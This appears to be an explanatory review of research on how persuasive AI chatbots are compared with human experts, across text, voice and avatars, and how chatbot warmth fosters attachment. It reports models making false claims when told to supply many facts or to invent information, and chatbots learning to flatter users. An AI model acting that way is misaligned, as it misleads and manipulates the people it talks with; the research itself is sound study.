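*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Seven of its 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. In five of those, the message had fewer than 200 words and came from a model in the old GPT-3 family. AI's ability to write more text faster can't help much when both sides write equally short messages and the reader never sees how long the writing took. But the meta-analysis included too few studies to show that the format made a difference.

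*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science*, suggests that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

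They also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. This is surprising if one expects a chatbot's influence to come from knowing its user, though these models had information only on people's opinions and some basic facts such as age and party, not their secrets.

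A separate team led by Lin had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), that team also found factual information to be one of the strongest predictors of success. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues predicted that AI could beat even elite human persuaders, because no human can produce so much information so quickly.

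### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it in a typed chat for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Their partner was either a human or a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and nobody told them which. The researchers instructed the models to supply information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

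The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The most persuasive amateurs, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

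| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Opinion change compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

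AI beat every human group, and it led the elite debaters by 4.6 points before they received coaching. Averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness. None of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments was above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

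For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned and trained with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. In an analysis of the first two experiments, AI's lead was 6.0 points before the debaters trained and 4.1 points afterward.

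The experts may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type. Competitive debaters make speeches, and canvassers presumably work mostly aloud. The chat software also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Workers in a scam compound have prepared lines and months of practice at a keyboard, so they might do better against AI than a debating champion would.

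### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote about 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI conversations to human length and speed. The limited AI averaged 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

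Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mostly removed information. Participants rated the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by six or seven points, and they rated the AI as more human.

The experiment changed message length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words may lose interest as well as see fewer facts. It is therefore unclear whether limiting message length would be enough as a safeguard, or whether messages would also have to arrive slowly.

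The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between human and AI persuaders.

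The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Coaching raised their number of claims by 54%, or 1.6 claims per conversation, so they must have gone from about three to fewer than five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims were probably more persuasive, or the debaters also persuaded people in some other way.

It is also unclear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. Both would be fairly sensible responses. But readers might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking about what is on it, and a manipulator could exploit that.

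Readers were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

An AI can become less truthful when it packs in more facts. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it had to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but changed opinions no more than before. A manipulator may therefore gain little by replacing a true claim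 with a false one, but also risks little, and some conclusions have no true evidence to support them.

### Confidence and sheer length as rival explanations

AI might also persuade people by sounding sure of itself. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz, and paid the humans a bonus for succeeding. When the task was to mislead, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. This experiment is closer to manipulation than the political ones, because the persuader was deliberately arguing for something false.

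Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. But when Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the writing together, the number of words no longer explained a significant part of Claude's advantage, and only the use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" did. Extreme words can't explain AI's advantage in general, because the AI models in the expert experiments used fewer of them than the humans did and were still more persuasive. Sounding confident may matter more in a quiz with two possible answers, where the reader mainly wants to know which one to pick.

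Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also wore off. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. The decline was clearest when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people followed its advice less often after they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments. People can therefore learn to distrust a persuasive AI when they know enough to recognize its false arguments, which would be harder with a political statistic or an investment tip.

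In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI argue with Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The AI became much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Roughly halving the length of its replies did not significantly weaken it, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief.

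These results support the idea that facts persuade people, and they probably conflict less than they seem to with the idea that AI wins through volume. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's effect in the expert experiments by about 4 of its 14 points. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, halving that number would reduce the effect by only about 2.6 points, or a fifth. Costello and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a drop of half, so they could easily have missed a drop of a fifth. Shorter replies may also contain more facts per word. A persuader probably needs good evidence first, and gains less and less from adding more.

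### What would happen if the AI had to speak

The expert experiments didn't use voice, so they can't show how well the same AI would persuade in speech. We can reasonably infer that speaking would limit its throughput advantage. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Ordinary speech runs at about 150. The table applies these speeds to a conversation in which the persuader replies six times.

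| | Six AI replies | Six debater replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 1,764 | 324 |
| Waiting time in text | A few seconds at most | 9.5 minutes |
| Reading time | 7.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to speak the same words | 11.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

In text, the AI's partner gets through all six replies in under eight minutes. The debater's partner spends almost eleven minutes, mostly waiting, on less than a fifth as many words. The AI delivers about eight times as many words per minute. Spoken aloud, its replies would take about two minutes each, nearly twelve in total, and few people would sit through them without interrupting. The debater could say everything in about two minutes and use the rest of the time to make more points.

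Letting people speak instead of type would not make them equal to an AI. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) found that people entered English text on a phone at 153 words a minute by speaking and 52 by typing. But they were copying phrases they had been given. The debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, probably because they also had to read their partner's message and think of an answer. If they spoke, they would still need time to think, and an AI would still have more facts ready.

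A synthetic voice could also talk faster than a person. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, found that listeners understood speech at 270 words a minute as well as at slower speeds, though comprehension dropped steeply at 315. At 270, the AI could speak its six replies in six and a half minutes, but it would sound more like a sped-up recording than a conversation partner.

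The slower delivery of speech might not protect listeners. They mostly can't go back to a doubtful claim as readers can, so a false statement might be easier to get away with in speech. A voice could also persuade people in ways unrelated to the amount of information it conveys. Only experiments that compare the same AI in text and speech can show the combined effect.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

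A manipulator usually wants someone to do something, and the information hypothesis explains actions less well than opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions, which required entering their own name and e-mail address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

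In the first experiment, models that supplied facts about the issue increased support for the petition much more than models with other instructions, but got no more signatures. Of the eight strategies compared in the second, supplying facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others and raised them by 23.7 points. Across conditions, effects on opinions and signatures were only weakly correlated (0.05 and 0.18).

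Those correlations come from only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they are very imprecise. A rise of 16.2 points is also large. Facts about the issue did get people to sign, but no better than stirring their emotions or helping them plan when and how to sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it, and who therefore needed evidence less than encouragement to sign.

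The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. An AI and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The AI was instructed to supply facts, though about what a donation would achieve rather than the problem in general.

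The experiment didn't include an AI limited to human speed, or one with different instructions, so it can't show that information caused the difference. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The gap was widest for helping them plan to act and for leading them step by step to a commitment. The two studies are compatible, because AI can be better than people at getting others to act even if the number of facts it supplies isn't the reason.

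This also limits what we can infer about speech. If a request for money works through commitment and planning, giving an AI a voice might make it somewhat worse at changing opinions but only slightly worse at getting people to pay. A donation of at most £1 is weak evidence about larger payments.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the political experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their ratings had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

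More of the effect survived in earlier studies with shorter gaps. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third did in the election experiments. Opinions seem to keep drifting back after that. Still, the 1.9 points suggest that some people had changed their minds and were not just being polite to the researchers.

How much this decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political campaign needs a changed opinion to last until election day, while a scammer needs it to last only until the victim pays. Most people in these experiments discussed each issue only once or a few times. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments before their effect wears off, but researchers don't yet know whether repetition would sustain the effect or make people tire of the arguments.

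## AI persuasion in text compared with voice, video and avatars

The AI systems that beat champion debaters did so in typed chat, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse with a voice. Several teams have compared channels, but they held different things constant, and some of their samples are tiny. Text was not significantly more persuasive than speech or video in any of the experiments below, but most of them removed AI's main advantage in text, which is how much it can write.

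### Recorded political messages

Studies of newspaper opinion pieces have found large, lasting changes in people's views on policy, while studies of political video advertising have mostly found small, brief effects. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) points out that these studies measured different things, so the gap may not mean that text persuades better. Advertising studies usually ask about candidates, and people may hold firmer opinions about candidates than about issues.

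Two experiments with 7,609 Americans compared the same messages as video and as text. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements on issues such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a transcript or saw neither. The transcripts reproduced every spoken word and described the important images, so viewers and readers got nearly the same information.

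The researchers asked people whether they believed the event in the clip had happened and, separately, whether they agreed with the clip's message. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they asked whether Sanders had really said this and whether college should be free.

Compared with a transcript, video increased belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but increased agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.27 puts the average viewer above about 61% of readers, and a gap of 0.1 puts them above about 54%.) People were also slightly more willing to share a video, by 0.08 in both experiments, but hardly more interested in learning about the topic. Across all 72 messages,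 the largest gain in agreement from video was smaller than the smallest gain in belief.

The difference in agreement between video and text can fairly be called "minimal", but the transcripts didn't change many minds either. Compared with receiving nothing, reading a transcript increased agreement by 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. Video therefore increased it by about 0.15 and 0.25, roughly double the effect of the same words in text.

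Wittenberg and colleagues think they probably overestimated video's advantage, because a transcript is duller than an article written for readers. But participants had to look at whatever they were given, and David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that people scrolling through a news feed might notice a video more than text. That would help video reach more people without making it more persuasive to each of them.

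For fraud, the result for belief may matter more than the result for agreement. Colin needs Hannah to believe that he has hurt his back, but he doesn't need to change her opinion on college fees. If the finding carries over to private messages, a clip of a man in a hospital bed would convince her more than a written description would. However, Hannah could also ask Colin questions, which nobody in these experiments could do.

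### A talking avatar and a typed chatbot

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared live conversations with an AI across channels. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different avatar: a beluga whale, imitations of the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The fifth typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes.

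The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, with 95 people in each group. Both had an ordinary, neutral character, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging. Before and after the conversation, participants looked at pictures of snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit, and chose between two versions of each product at the same price, one with less packaging.

After adjustment for their earlier choices and personal characteristics, people who spoke with the avatar of the unnamed woman chose 0.398 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.103 to 0.674). That is equivalent to about two in five people switching one product. The q-value, a p-value corrected for multiple comparisons, was 0.007. People who spoke with the other three avatars chose 0.504 to 0.604 more of these products than the chatbot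 group, and the effects of the four avatars did not differ significantly from one another.

The text chatbot had no measurable effect. People who used it chose only 0.002 more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. In the expert experiments, by contrast, text chatbots moved political opinions by more than ten points out of 100. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's chatbot wrote short replies, could bring up the benefits of refill packs once, and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked. It couldn't supply the stream of facts that seems to make AI persuasive in writing. The avatar had the same limits, so the comparison is fair, but the result is weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot is when it can write at length.

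The experiment also can't show which part of the avatar made the difference. The avatar added a picture and a synthetic voice, and participants answered it aloud instead of typing. The pictures were apparently still images, so facial expressions are an unlikely explanation. Hearing a voice may have mattered, but speaking aloud may have too. Someone who says out loud that she'll buy refills might feel more committed to buying them than someone who types the same words. The wording also differed somewhat, because the typed and spoken conversations ran on separate software. An automated classifier found language that encouraged reflection in 84% of the chatbot's passages and 72% of the unnamed woman's.

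Participants chose products by clicking on pictures, but they paid nothing and received no products. Even those who had no conversation chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, so the task seems to have suggested which answer the researchers wanted. People who had just spoken with a friendly voice may have been more eager to give that answer.

The unnamed woman had no clear advantage on other outcomes. Her lead over the chatbot on environmental attitudes was 0.106 points on a seven-point scale (q = 0.296). Participants could also pledge part of their bonus to a climate cause, the closest the experiment came to a real cost. None of the avatars significantly increased these pledges compared with no conversation.

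People rated the avatar of the unnamed woman and the text chatbot as equally credible, at an average of 4.69 out of 7. The avatar therefore seems to have influenced their choices without seeming more trustworthy, attractive or expert. If so, people can't rely on a feeling of greater trust to alert them to an avatar's extra influence.

About two months later, 287 people returned. Only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation. The unnamed woman's group had an estimated lead of 0.257 over the no-conversation group, but the confidence interval ran from −0.244 to 0.757, so her influence could have disappeared or persisted in full. Some participants had spoken with their avatar again before the follow-up, so it doesn't measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

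### Talking to an older self

Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), including Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, did more to separate the effect of the voice from that of the face in *Future You*. Each participant had a seven-to-ten-minute conversation with Claude 4, which played the participant thirty years older, with invented memories based on their own life story and hopes.

The experiment had 92 participants in four groups of 23. In three of the groups, an AI played the participant's future self. The text group typed to the AI and saw a still portrait of themselves that software had aged by thirty years. The voice group saw the same kind of portrait but spoke with the AI, which answered in a clone of their own voice. The avatar group did the same, but the portrait also moved its face and lips. The control group talked to a neutral voice that didn't play their future self. The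 voice group therefore differed from the text group only in speaking and hearing a voice, and the avatar group differed from the voice group only in seeing the portrait move.

The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI (p = 0.711) or how persuasive they found it (p = 0.199). Compared with the control group, people felt more connected to their future selves after all three versions, with gains of 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar. The differences between the three were not significant. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters far more than its form.

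The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 23 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, roughly eight times video's effect on agreement in the political experiments. Judging by its confidence interval, the unnamed woman's advantage over the text chatbot was about 0.4 standard deviations, after adjustment for earlier choices. Groups of 23 would miss an effect of that size about three times in four. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people per group. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their sample suits only medium to large effects, so their results can rule out only a very large effect of voice or a moving face.

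An older version of oneself is also an unusual conversation partner. People may find their own cloned voice touching or creepy, and we could infer little from either reaction about how they respond to a stranger's voice.

The channel may have affected what people talked about. Careers, business and advice made up 53% of the messages in text conversations. Reflections on life and the future made up 19% of messages in text, 26% in voice and 31% with the avatar. Each percentage comes from only 23 conversations, so a few talkative people could have shifted it. If the pattern is real, people might tell a speaking AI more about what they want from life and a text-based AI more about their work and money, and a manipulator could use either kind of information.

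### Two speech experiments without a direct comparison

In June 2026, Moore, Goodman and colleagues reported experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*). After every message, they asked participants how much they agreed with the claim, to see when opinions moved. Most participants typed, but a group of 24 spoke with the AI and heard its replies.

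The 24 people who spoke (p = 0.002) and the 32 who typed (p < 0.001) both changed their opinions more than a control group of only nine people, who chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Moore and colleagues did not test speech against text. The smaller p-value for typing doesn't mean that text was more persuasive, because p-values also depend on the number of participants and how much their answers varied.

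Even a direct test would have been hard to interpret, because people in the audio group also saw a transcript and could read whatever they had missed. They were also paid more and typically took about 12 minutes, compared with about nine in the text groups. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people while speaking, but not that speech made it more persuasive.

A much larger experiment at Brigham Young University, *The Sound of Persuasion*, tested whether a male or female voice changes how persuasive an AI is. Its 4,300 participants talked by phone with an AI that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The AI always followed the same instructions, but the researchers randomly assigned it a male or female voice. The two voices were equally persuasive overall. The female voice did worse when it argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women, while the male voice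 had no similar penalty.

This experiment had no text condition, so it can't show whether the phone calls were more persuasive than text would have been. But it shows a possible drawback of adding a voice. Most voices suggest a sex, which a text chatbot can leave unstated, and listeners may find the argument less persuasive because of it. The result of a comparison between text and voice may therefore depend on which voice the researchers pick, and most pick only one.

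### Trust in the same answers

Trust and persuasion are different outcomes. People can trust a chatbot's answers about medicine without changing their opinions, and the shopping experiment suggests that a chatbot can change people's choices without earning more trust. Trust still matters for manipulation, because someone who trusts a false answer may act on it without checking.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans ask what looked like an AI system 20 prepared questions, such as whether milk is safe to drink two days after its date. Everyone read the same scripted answers, but half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

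People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.2 times as high (a coefficient of 0.1), though the effect was about half as large for questions about medication. They also found the system slightly more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall or think it less risky to rely on the answers, and they were just as likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere.

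The accuracy result is probably less certain than reported. Its reported standard error is 0.004, while the models for risk and checking, which used the same participants, have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. An error of 0.004 is implausibly small given how much the ratings varied. With a more realistic error of about 0.035, the result would still be statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so.

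A later paper partly supports it. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare 1,530 people from four generations. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and found its answers least accurate. Adding speech increased perceived accuracy overall, and the researchers found no sign that its effect differed between generations. The two papers are so similar that they may share some participants, in which case the second isn't independent confirmation.

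Older research also suggests that a synthetic voice can increase trust. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of people cooperated better when a synthetic voice delivered their messages than when they used text chat. They also cite a 2005 study in which people trusted an online shop's help service more when it had a synthetic voice.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, got a different result when speech replaced text instead of accompanying it. Sixteen people looked up health information through a chat page, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside, all using answers from GPT-4. People trusted the information more in text than from the robot (p = 0.024), but the difference between text and the smart speaker was not significant (p = 0.628).

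In interviews, participants said they were used to looking up health information in writing, found reading easier than listening, and liked that they could go back to an earlier answer. Several thought numbered lists worked well on a screen but overloaded them when spoken. The robot also couldn't move, so it may have seemed more like a strange loudspeaker than a companion. These findings come from an early report on the project behind *Interface Matters* (2025). The project's web page, *Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces* (2023), mentions 20 participants, but even that many would be too few to detect a modest difference between text and speech.

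The results from Cohn's and Sun's teams are compatible. Participants in Cohn's experiments could still read everything they heard, while Sun's participants heard the answer instead of reading it. A voice might therefore make people trust information slightly more when it accompanies the text, and slightly less when it replaces the text.

### What the comparisons imply for text

| Study | Channels | Sample | Outcome | Result |
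|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Recorded video, transcript or nothing | 7,609 | Belief that the event happened; agreement with the message | Video ahead of text by 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations on belief, and by 0.08 and 0.11 on agreement |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Talking avatar, text chatbot or no conversation | 576 | Low-packaging choices out of four | Unnamed avatar ahead of text by 0.398 |
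| Albrecht and colleagues | Text, voice or moving avatar, plus a control voice | 92 | Ratings of trust and persuasiveness | No significant difference |
| Moore and colleagues | Speech with transcript, text or unrelated chat | 24, 32 and 9 | Change in agreement | Speech and text both ahead of unrelated chat; not tested against each other |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Phone call with a male or female voice | 4,300 | Change in political views | No overall difference between voices; no text group |
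| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Text with or without speech | 2,165 | Perceived accuracy; overall trust | Speech slightly increased perceived accuracy but not overall trust |
| Cohn and colleagues (2026) | Text with or without speech | 1,530 | Perceived accuracy in four generations | Speech increased it, with no sign of a difference between generations |
| Sun and colleagues | Text, smart speaker or robot | 16 | Trust in health information | Text ahead of the robot; no significant difference from the speaker |

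These results count against the claim that text-only channels make manipulation and attachment easier, at least for persuasion. When the larger experiments found a difference between text and another channel, it favoured the version with a voice. The experiments in which people heard or read their political opponents also favoured voice. The only significant result in favour of text came from a study of 16 people, who trusted it more than a motionless robot.

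The advantage of voice and video is also mostly small. The largest effect on behaviour comes from one experiment with imaginary purchases, and it did not extend to attitudes or pledges of money. A company that gives its chatbot a face and a voice has little reason to expect a large change in how many people it persuades.

But these experiments hardly test the advantage AI gets from writing a lot very quickly. Wittenberg and colleagues gave readers the words of a short video, Cohn's team used brief scripted answers, and the shopping chatbot had to keep its replies short. The experiments therefore don't measure what an AI might lose by having to speak.

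A rough calculation suggests that the persuasive gain from a voice and face could roughly cancel the loss from speaking more slowly. Speaking the AI's long replies takes about 1.6 times as long as reading them. If a speaking AI made 1.6 times fewer factual claims in the same time, the pattern in the expert experiments implies that it would change opinions by about 1.7 points less on a 100-point scale. The AI that had to write at human length and speed lost about 4 points. Video's advantage of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations would be worth 2 or 3 points if people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. These numbers come from very different experiments, and a recorded advertisement is not a conversation, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

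An experiment could separate the effects of length and voice by comparing three versions of the same AI. The first would write with no length limit, the second would write only as much as it could have said aloud in the same time, and the third would speak. Comparing the first two would show the effect of length, and comparing the last two would show the effect of voice. To test for manipulation, the researchers would also need to make some of the AI's claims false and measure whether people acted on them.

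## Attachment to chatbots in text and in voice

Most of the persuasion experiments were too short to measure attachment, but two large experiments followed chatbot users for four weeks. One team varied how warmly a chatbot wrote, and the other varied whether it wrote or spoke.

The hyperpersonal model gives a reason to expect more attachment in text, but Walther designed it for conversations between people, and some parts of it apply to chatbots better than others.

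### Which parts of the hyperpersonal model fit a machine

ELIZA, which still fooled some judges in the Turing test, is the classic early case of attachment to a chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what someone typed, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and sent back a question or prompt. A remark about a brother might get the reply "Tell me more about your family." Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

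ELIZA shows how much meaning readers can add to a chatbot's replies, though one request for privacy is not evidence of attachment. Weizenbaum had the program imitate a therapist because therapists can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a therapist responds to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same of the program, although it understood nothing.

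Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, suggest that text may let users imagine whatever personality they prefer for a chatbot. A voice settles some details, including whether the speaker sounds male or female. This imagining is close to what the hyperpersonal model calls idealisation, which carries over to modern chatbots and should be easier in text than in voice.

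Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found signs that users carry their impression of one chatbot over to another. They had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. They may have projected a familiar personality onto the new chatbot. A more mundane explanation is that some people give everything high ratings, and that the novelty of the new chatbot hid this habit for the first two weeks.

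Colin benefits from writing because his voice might reveal his temper. A chatbot has no private life to conceal, and its developer controls how it comes across in writing and can design a synthetic voice with mostly appealing features. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI's advanced voice mode sighed, paused to take breaths and became so flirtatious in a live demonstration that the company cut the sound. Text therefore gives a chatbot little of the advantage in selective self-presentation that it gives a human sender.

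Time to edit also matters less with a chatbot, which can produce a polished reply as easily in speech as in text. Text still has benefits for the user, such as time to choose their words and a transcript to reread.

The feedback loop may be stronger with a chatbot than with a person. Hannah's compliment made Colin act more patiently for one message, but he could have been tired or annoyed the next day. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so affectionate messages tend to get affectionate answers. Hwang and colleagues note that chatbots are always available and that users don't worry about annoying them. The chatbots' affirming replies encourage people to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and makes people rely on them more.

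Companies can strengthen this loop if they train a chatbot by rewarding replies that people like in short conversations, because it may learn to flatter users or imitate their feelings. But a spoken chatbot can be just as agreeable and available as a typed one. Of the model's four parts, only idealisation clearly favours text when the partner is a machine, and a pleasant voice could easily outweigh that advantage.

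### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour can produce attachment. They adjusted how strongly a model displayed relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing simulated emotion, claiming to have lived through things, gradually revealing more about itself and showing an interest in the user.

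They made the adjustment with a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to those numbers to bring out a trait. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. The model was warmest at λ = +1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, the vector is hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

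In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults had a five-to-ten-minute conversation with Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy with one of five versions of the model, which either could or couldn't draw on their earlier chats. The model takes in and produces only text, so the experiment appears to have taken place entirely in writing.

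After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Each week they also answered questions about attachment. The measure of separation distress was how sad they felt when conversations ended.

| Rating | Warm versions compared with cold versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
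| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.47 |

Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random and asked everyone to talk for a similar amount of time, so these differences are good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. But they compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot warmer might have a smaller effect.

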